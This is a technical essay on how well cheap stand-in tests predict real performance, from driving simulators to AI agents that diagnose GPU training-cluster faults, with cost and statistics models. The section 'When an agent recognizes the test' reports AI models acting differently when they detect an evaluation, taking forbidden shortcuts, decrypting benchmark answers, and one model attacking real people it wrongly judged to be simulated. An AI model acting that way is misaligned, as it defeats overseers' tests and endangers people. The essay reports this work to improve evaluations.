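In an early study, *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) found that open-loop results could be a poor guide to driving. They trained 45 driving models and tested them both open-loop and closed-loop, using the CARLA simulator for the closed-loop tests. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two models had similar steering errors, but one crashed on every trip and the other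 completed most of them. The first typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and such brief mistakes hardly change an average over hours of driving.

The correlation rose substantially, to 0.77, when the researchers added images from two cameras that pointed 30 degrees to the left and right. These images resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, so they test whether the software can recover. Changing the error measure also helped. A measure that ignored errors that were small relative to the steering angle identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, compared with 6 for the usual squared error.

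Later work confirmed that some open-loop scores are nearly useless. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that the best open-loop method in the 2023 nuPlan driving competition did poorly in closed loop. They also cite a simple program that matched the best open-loop results on another dataset using only the car's speed and acceleration.

Distance from the human driver's path didn't predict driving quality in Wang and colleagues' comparison of seven driving systems. If it had, systems with smaller errors would have driven better, and the correlation ρ would be close to −1. They report −0.36, but the figures in their table give about −0.14, and neither is close to −1. Without the worst-driving system, the correlation becomes positive, at 0.37.

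*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test between the two extremes. The driving software plans a four-second path, and NAVSIM simulates the car following it while the other cars keep to their recorded paths. The score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, rather than on similarity to the human driver. This score predicted closed-loop results better than nuPlan's older open-loop score did. Shortening the closed-loop test from 15 seconds to 4 improved the prediction further, while letting the other cars react made little difference.

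Wang and colleagues found a correlation (ρ) of 0.90 between NAVSIM scores and closed-loop scores for eight systems. NAVSIM predicted closed-loop scores much better than distance from the human's path did, but with so few systems, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.43 to 0.99. SafeDrive ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test. NAVSIM rewarded its very cautious driving, while the closed-loop test penalized slow driving.

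Another limitation of all these driving studies is that their closed-loop tests are simulations too. They show how well one stand-in predicts another that takes more compute, whereas Li and colleagues compared SIMPLER with real robots.

### From driving logs to training logs

Tests of diagnosis fall into similar groups.

| Driving test | Equivalent for a training job |
|---|---|
| Compare each steering angle with a human's | Compare each of the agent's probes with what an engineer did |
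| Simulate the car's own path past recorded traffic | Let the agent choose its probes in a state snapshot |
| Let the car drive among traffic that reacts | Let the agent work on a live job, where probes and repairs have effects |

An agent would lose points on the first kind of test for finding the fault by a different route from the engineer's, so that test is probably the worst choice. A snapshot is better, but testers should also record evidence away from the engineer's route, as the side cameras did. Even if the engineer suspected the network immediately, the snapshot should contain the data loader's call stacks and the results of GPU tests that found no fault. An agent that starts with the wrong idea can then discover its mistake. The extra evidence reduces the problem of unrecorded probes but can't eliminate it.

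SafeDrive's fall has a close parallel in cluster diagnosis. An agent can run 50 probes on a snapshot without penalty, but thousands of GPUs may sit idle while it runs them on a live cluster. A snapshot test should therefore penalize the agent for the time each probe would have taken.

Replay may still predict performance better for diagnostic agents than for self-driving cars. A car has to react many times a second, and each error changes what its sensors record next. A diagnostic agent may need only a dozen probes, and reading a log usually doesn't change the training job. NAVSIM's better results over shorter periods suggest that replay is most reliable for short investigations.

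Another advantage is that a tester can run exactly the same PyTorch, NCCL and training code as a production job, whereas a robotics researcher has to approximate friction and the weight of a can. If a small job hangs because one rank takes a different code path, the hang is real rather than simulated. The remaining differences from production come from the number of ranks, the amount of noise and whatever the tester has replaced.

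Rare hardware faults are harder to simulate than a robot arm. Li and colleagues could adjust their simulated arm until it matched recorded movements, but no settled model exists of how a defective GPU behaves. ByteDance's faulty GPUs differed so much in how often they made errors that closely matching one in simulation would reveal little about another.

Randomization is more attractive here than it was for SIMPLER. A tester could vary the rate, size and pattern of the errors and rank the agents separately under each version. If the order is the same in every version, the tester doesn't need to know which one is most realistic. If the order changes, the tester can't use the stand-in to rank agents on that kind of fault until someone has better measurements. Averaging all the versions, as Li and colleagues did, would hide any change in the order.

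### A validation study for training clusters

None of the studies of training clusters described so far ranked several agents on both a stand-in and a real cluster. Another team may have done so, perhaps inside a company that had no reason to publish the results.

A reasonable study could use a cluster of 64 nodes, or 512 GPUs, and go like this:

1. Choose 12 agents from at least four families of language models. Wang and colleagues cite a study at Waymo in which open-loop results predicted closed-loop failures within one family of driving models but not across families.
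2. Prepare ten faults of each of six types: a diverging code path, a stalled data loader, a dead network card, a slow GPU, a slow link and a corrupted gradient. Add ten healthy jobs.
3. Create each fault on both the stand-in and the cluster, with the same training code, the same severity and the same position in the process groups.
4. Run the agents on the stand-in and publish their predicted order before anyone sees a cluster result.
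5. Run the agents on the cluster in random order, restoring the same checkpoint before each attempt.
6. Compare the scores, then repeat the comparison on natural failures that nobody used to build or adjust the stand-in.

The cluster part would involve 840 attempts. At half an hour each, they would take 420 hours, or 17.5 days of exclusive use.

#### How certain the ranking would be

The number of agents limits the precision of the result. A common approximation converts ρ to *z* = artanh(ρ), which for *n* agents has a standard error of about

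√((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3))

If the study found a ρ of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval would be as follows.

| Agents | Interval |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.72 to 0.97 |

Six agents would therefore be too few to rule out a weak relationship, but twelve would be enough. The true interval would be somewhat wider, though, because agents that share a language model aren't fully independent.

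The agents' scores are uncertain too. An agent that diagnoses 60% of 60 faults has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the ranking of two agents with similar scores could easily reverse by chance. To measure this effect, the tester can split the cluster faults into two random halves and rank the agents on each. If the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.8, a correlation of 0.8 between the stand-in and the cluster is no evidence against the stand-in.

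The tester should also report MMRV and the average difference between stand-in and cluster scores. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, reports this difference separately as the mean bias error. For stand-in X in the first table, the average difference would be −30 points.

#### Results for each type of fault

A stand-in could predict cluster scores well for hangs but not for slow links, so the tester should publish the bias for each fault type. Ranking 12 agents within a fault type would be unreliable, because each would have only ten attempts.

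Combining fault types in one correlation can also be misleading. *H2RBench* (2026), a robotics benchmark, calculates its correlations over 16 method-task pairs and reports rank violations separately by task. Suppose every agent diagnoses about 90% of code faults and 30% of slow links on both the stand-in and the cluster. A correlation over all pairs of agents and fault types would be very high, even if the stand-in couldn't distinguish a good agent from a bad one. The main ρ should therefore use one overall score per agent.

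OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) shows the same effect. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and used the replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But for GPT-5.4, whose predictions the researchers fixed before looking at the results, the method was no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model, although it was better at predicting large changes. The validation study needs a similarly simple baseline, such as ranking the agents by their scores on an ordinary coding test, to check whether the stand-in predicts the cluster results any better.

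#### Natural failures

At about 4 faults per 1,000 servers per day, close to the rates at StepFun and Lablup, a 64-node cluster would take about 11 weeks to produce 20 natural failures. Each failure happens only once, but if a permanently broken part caused it, the tester can keep the node and put it back into the job for each agent. For other failures, the tester would have to rely on snapshots.

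These failures make it possible to tell two problems apart. If the agents rank differently on the stand-in than on the cluster with the same injected faults, the problem is the stand-in. If those two rankings agree but the order changes on natural failures, the injected faults weren't realistic enough. Williams and colleagues separated their errors in a similar way and found that the largest came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software environments, rather than from changes in what users asked.

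### When an agent recognizes the test

An agent may behave differently if it realizes that the cluster is simulated, and recent models often consider this possibility. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The model might have the same suspicion during real work, so the 96% figure doesn't show how often it can tell tests from real work.

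Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether records of its own earlier work came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and 5% of simulated ones that began with real conversations. The ordinary tests included OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which OpenAI had built from its own research problems, so using real incidents is not enough to make a test look real. The model mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

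A crude stand-in for a cluster would have many such features. The loss values might be meaningless, the communication times might be identical at every step, or only 8 of 1,024 ranks might have temperature readings. Answering an unrecorded probe with "this test is not available" is a useful safeguard, but it can also reveal to the agent that it is being tested, because a real network tool would never print that message.

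Recognizing a test can change an agent's score even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. The agent can assume that the test contains a planted fault and enough evidence to find it. It may then blame the first odd reading, a strategy that works well on most stand-ins but badly on a real cluster, where many odd readings are harmless. Including healthy jobs and realistic distractions in the test makes this strategy less successful.

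An agent's belief about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognizes the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right objective improved its results and telling it a wrong one made them worse. An agent that thinks a diagnosis test is about caution might skip a network test that it would run on a real cluster.

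Test recognition distorts a ranking most when it affects some agents' behaviour more than others'. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of taking a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The order stayed the same, but the gap between the models doubled from 23 to 46 percentage points. The result is tentative and comes from one task. If it applies more widely, a model might ignore a leaked fault label in an obvious test but use a similar shortcut during real work.

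Other models instead exploit a test once they recognize it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Claude Opus 4.6 identified a public benchmark and decrypted its answers. An agent could exploit a stand-in built from public incident records in a similar way.

The validation study can measure these effects directly. A separate model can try to distinguish the agents' stand-in records from their cluster records, and the tester can then remove the features that model relies on. The tester can also run some faults twice, once with an obvious sign of a test and once without it, and compare the diagnoses. Williams and colleagues used a similar method to improve an imitation of software tools, in which a language model invented each tool's response. When the language model had access to the original record, the code and past responses,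 its output fooled the detector 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a convincing response can still be false. If the language model invented a passing network test for a broken link, the result would look real and mislead the agent's diagnosis.

Faults injected on the real cluster are also tests, and an agent may recognize them as such or wrongly conclude that the whole cluster is simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside its test. In reruns, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. Testers should therefore give agents no access to other users' jobs, even if they clearly tell the agents that the cluster is real.

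## What each kind of test costs

The validation study outlined above would occupy 512 GPUs for 17.5 days, or about 215,000 GPU-hours. To price a study like this, the tester can start with one trial:

G × p × (setup + warm-up + wait for the fault + investigation + restoration) + M + E

*G* is the number of GPUs and *p* is the hourly price of one GPU. The times in brackets are in hours. *M* is the cost of running the agent's language model, and *E* is the cost of the engineers' time. The tester multiplies the result by the number of agents, faults and repeats, then adds the one-off cost of building the test. Wang and colleagues, who built Cloud-OpsBench, point out that every trial of a live test incurs the cost of the whole cycle, so large comparisons quickly become expensive.

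### The price of a GPU-hour

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives these prices for 28 November 2026.

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Change in a week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% |

The article doesn't name the index behind these prices, and different measures can disagree. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53. The market also changes quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes high prices and almost no availability early in the year, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply.

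An hourly price is also misleading if nobody will rent out a cluster by the hour. Small numbers of GPUs are easy to rent this way. Massed Compute's *Rent NVIDIA Cloud GPUs On Demand* advertises a one-hour minimum and setup in about 90 seconds. Large connected clusters usually require a longer commitment. The investor Tunguz (2026) writes that the GPU cloud company CoreWeave raised its minimum contract from one year to three. However, the investment newsletter *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) lists CoreWeave contracts of only three to six months, so the terms may depend on the customer or have changed during the year.

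Short contracts cost much more than long ones. The newsletter puts three-to-six-month contracts at about $40 million a year per megawatt of capacity, and five-year contracts at $9.7 to $18.7 million. If each GPU uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the network and cooling, that is roughly $9 per GPU-hour for the short contracts and $2 to $4 for the long ones.

The examples below use $3 per GPU-hour, close to the H100 price. They assume the tester can use a cluster for just the hours needed, perhaps because their company already has one. A tester who had to rent 1,024 GPUs for 90 days at that price would pay $6.6 million, however few trials they ran.

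### Four ways to get a failure

| Source of the failure | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a natural failure on 1,024 GPUs | About 83,000 on average | $250,000 | One failure of unpredictable type |
| Injecting a fault on 1,024 GPUs for an hour | 1,024 | $3,072 | One trial of one agent |
| NVIDIA's 34 small experiments | At most 252 | $756 | 34 trials of one analyser |
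| Capturing a snapshot on 1,024 GPUs | About 2,048 | $6,144 | One incident that every agent can investigate |

#### Waiting for a natural failure

At Meta's rate of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 128 eight-GPU servers would have one about every 3.4 days. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, the average wait for an interruption would cost $167,000. A smaller cluster wouldn't reduce that cost, because halving the number of GPUs doubles the average wait. If failures arrive at random, one wait in twenty would last more than ten days and cost over $500,000.

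Waiting for a particular kind of failure costs far more than waiting for any failure. Watchdog timeouts made up 9% of Meta's interruptions, so waiting for one would take about 930,000 GPU-hours on average and cost $2.8 million.

These figures assume that the cluster does nothing useful while the tester waits for a failure. A company already training a model on the cluster pays only for the time the job stays broken while an agent investigates. This is by far the cheapest way to get natural failures, but the engineers must be willing to delay the restart.

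#### Injecting a fault on the same cluster

A one-hour trial on 1,024 GPUs could consist of 15 minutes to start the job, 5 to warm up, 10 for the watchdog to time out, 20 for the investigation and 10 to restore the cluster. The average natural failure costs as much as 81 of these trials.

The cluster costs about $51 a minute, so an agent that makes ten probes and takes two minutes over each leaves the GPUs idle for 20 minutes at a cost of $1,024. The tester could save about $400 by cutting the watchdog's limit from ten minutes to two, but a healthy job with a long pause might then time out as well.

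At $3 per GPU-hour, the validation study would cost about $645,000. Its cluster would probably have two or three natural failures during the 17.5 days. These would spoil the trials they interrupted, but the tester could save the evidence and use it later.

#### NVIDIA's small experiments

The jobs in NVIDIA's fault-injection loop use 2, 4 or 8 nodes each, for a total of 126 nodes across 34 jobs. With four GPUs per node and a half-hour limit, they use at most 252 GPU-hours, or about $22 per job on average. They are cheap partly because the analyser starts after a job has ended, when its GPUs are free. An agent that needed to run network tests on the broken job would keep those GPUs in use for longer, which would raise the cost.

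The type of GPU and idle reserved time could both raise the cost. NVIDIA wrote its scripts for its GB200 machines, which use Blackwell GPUs, and at the B200 price the experiments would cost up to $2,400. The loop runs two jobs at a time, which occupy 64 GPUs when both need eight nodes. A tester who reserved all 64 for the full 8.5 hours would pay for 544 GPU-hours, more than twice what the jobs use.

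The GPU-hours also depend on which model the job trains. NVIDIA's alternative job, which trains Nemotron 3 Super, needs at least eight nodes. An experiment with it could use 16 GPU-hours, compared with 4 for a two-node experiment with the small Llama model.

#### Capturing a snapshot

A tester could capture a dead network card on 128 nodes in about two hours. Starting the job and waiting for the watchdog would take about 30 minutes. Testing every pair of nodes, and the larger groups needed for a binary search, would take another 67 minutes if tests on separate nodes ran in parallel. Replacing the card and checking that the job worked would take the rest.

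Capturing the snapshot costs $6,144, as much as two live trials on the same cluster, so using it is cheaper than live trials from the third run onwards. If 12 agents each investigated the snapshot five times, the capture would cost about $102 per run.

Recording a slow link would cost much more, because the network tests would have to run one at a time. All 8,191 would take 68 hours and cost about $210,000, nearly as much as waiting for a natural failure. The tester would have to record far fewer tests, and some agents will ask for one that wasn't recorded.

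#### Emulating the cluster

Jia and colleagues report that the emulator PrismLLM cut the GPU-hours spent on evaluation by 87.5% in a system for choosing training settings at Alibaba, and that the system found settings up to 3.10% better than those chosen by experts. A similar saving would cut the cost of the one-hour injected fault from $3,072 to $384. But the 87.5% is weak evidence of what a test of diagnosis would save, because tuning needs only an accurate iteration time and memory use, while diagnosis also needs evidence from the ranks that PrismLLM doesn't really run.

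Recording can also use up much of the saving if the tester needs every rank's real code path. A full recording of a 2,048-GPU job takes nine hours on 32 GPUs and would cost $864 before PrismLLM measured any timings, compared with $6,144 for one hour on the real cluster. Once the recording and timing are done, emulation on two eight-GPU nodes costs $48 an hour, so PrismLLM is most economical when many trials can use one recording.

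### Costs beyond the GPUs

A simulator uses little or no GPU time, so most of its cost is the work of engineers, who must keep it up to date with the software it imitates. Jia and colleagues point out that SimAI needs its own imitation of the training framework and that Phantora's developers model GPU operations and network behaviour by hand. Kernels (the small programs that run on GPUs) change often, and a new generation of GPUs arrives about every two years. After each change, engineers may have to measure the hardware again or rewrite part of the simulator.

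Small real jobs need maintenance too. To use NVIDIA's loop with a framework other than Megatron, a tester must change the scripts that run and analyse the job. Shrinking a job can also create problems that never occur in production. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a smaller batch left too little work to fill the pipeline's schedule, which engineers had to handle as a special case.

If maintaining the stand-in takes one engineer a week each month, at an assumed $100 an hour, it costs $48,000 a year. That would pay for about 16 one-hour trials on 1,024 GPUs, so a stand-in that replaces fewer trials than that each year costs more than it saves.

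Other costs are easier to overlook:

- Some setups fail. Of the 800 faults planned for Cloud-OpsBench, 46 didn't pass the check, which raised the cost of each usable case by about 6%. If a fifth of the trials on 1,024 GPUs failed, each usable one would cost $3,840.
- Engineers have to check the scoring. Ten minutes on each of NVIDIA's 34 experiments would cost about $570, most of the price of the GPUs.
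- Recordings take up storage, though this is usually cheap. At an assumed 2 cents per gigabyte a month, 100 incidents with 17 GB of logs each would cost $34 a month.

The cost of model usage depends on the agent, and published figures for agents that diagnose training jobs are hard to find. At an assumed $10 per investigation, the 840 attempts in the validation study would cost $8,400, about 1% of the total. Once a snapshot has been captured, model usage is the main cost of testing with it. At the same rate, testing twelve agents five times on each of 100 snapshots would cost $60,000.

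Spending more on model usage doesn't guarantee a better diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.1, in several kinds of agent software and found similar accuracy but very different token use. Testers should publish the average cost per investigation beside each agent's score. Otherwise, an agent may look better simply because more money was spent on running it.

### How much certainty the money buys

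If an agent solves a proportion *p* of *n* independent trials, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 34 trials and a success rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 13.4 percentage points, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 93%. Halving the margin takes four times as many trials. The table shows the GPU cost of testing one agent at that success rate.

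| Margin of error | Trials | Small experiments at $22 | Injected faults on 1,024 GPUs | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.4 points | 34 | $750 | $104,000 | $8.5 million |
| 10 points | 62 | $1,400 | $190,000 | $15.5 million |
| 5 points | 246 | $5,400 | $756,000 | $62 million |

NVIDIA's 34 experiments provide less certainty than the first row suggests, because they aren't independent. Twelve of them stall a GPU, and an analyser that can find one stalled GPU can probably find most of the others. In the extreme case, where the analyser either always solves a type of fault or never does, the 34 experiments are only as informative as about five independent ones, and the margin is more than 30 points.

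Similarly, repeating the same fault averages out the randomness in the agent's answers but doesn't show how the agent would do on other faults. On a live cluster, a new fault costs about as much as a repeat, so the tester should usually choose the new fault.

Snapshots make repeats much cheaper. Suppose that the randomness in an agent's answers and the differences between faults contribute equally to the variance of the results. The best number of repeats for each snapshot is then

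√(cost of capture / cost of one attempt by every agent)

If a snapshot costs $6,144 to capture and each of 12 agents costs $10 per run, the best number of runs per agent on each snapshot is √(6,144/120), or about seven. Beyond that, the money is better spent on capturing another snapshot.

### Dividing a budget between cheap and real trials

A tester can use a few trials on the real cluster to correct the agent's score from many cheap trials on small jobs. The tester gives the agent the same few faults on both, calculates how much higher or lower it scores on the real cluster on average, and adds that difference to its score on the remaining small-job trials.

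If a trial costs $3,082 on the real cluster and $32 on the small job, including the cost of the model, a tester with $100,000 could run 32 cluster trials and no small ones. Alternatively, they could run 30 faults on both the cluster and the small job, and another 200 on the small job alone. The figures in the table are for an agent assumed to solve 80% of faults in both settings. "Agreement" is the share of the 30 paired faults that the agent either solves in both settings or fails to solve in both.

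| Plan | Agreement | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 32 real trials | Not applicable | 13.9 points |
| 30 pairs and 200 small trials | 97% | 8.3 points |
| 30 pairs and 200 small trials | 90% | 12.6 points |
| 30 pairs and 200 small trials | 68% | 21.0 points |

At 97% agreement, the small trials are well worth their cost. Getting the same margin from real trials alone would take about 89 of them and cost $274,000. Below about 87% agreement, adjusting the score with the small trials gives a worse estimate than 32 real trials alone. In the last row, success on the small job is unrelated to success on the real cluster. Agreement is still 68%, because an agent that usually succeeds in both settings will often succeed in both on the same fault by chance.

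The tester won't know in advance how often the paired results will agree, so it makes sense to start with perhaps ten pairs. Ten are too few to measure agreement precisely, but if the results disagree in four or five of them, the tester can stop and spend the rest of the money on real trials.

A tester who can't afford any paired trials has no way to measure the bias, and running more cheap trials won't remove it. For an agent with a success rate of 80%, a stand-in that is wrong by a proportion *b* is no more accurate than

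0.16/b²

real trials, however many times the tester uses it. With a bias of 5 percentage points, the stand-in is worth at most 64 real trials, or $197,000 of GPU time. With a bias of 10 points it is worth 16, or $49,000, about the same as a year of maintenance in the earlier example. With a bias of 20 points it is worth only 4, or $12,000, and the tester would do better to spend the maintenance money on the cluster.

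These limits apply when a tester needs to know an agent's actual success rate. If the tester only needs to choose between agents, a cheap test with a bias of 20 percentage points could still be worth its price, as long as the bias is the same for every agent.
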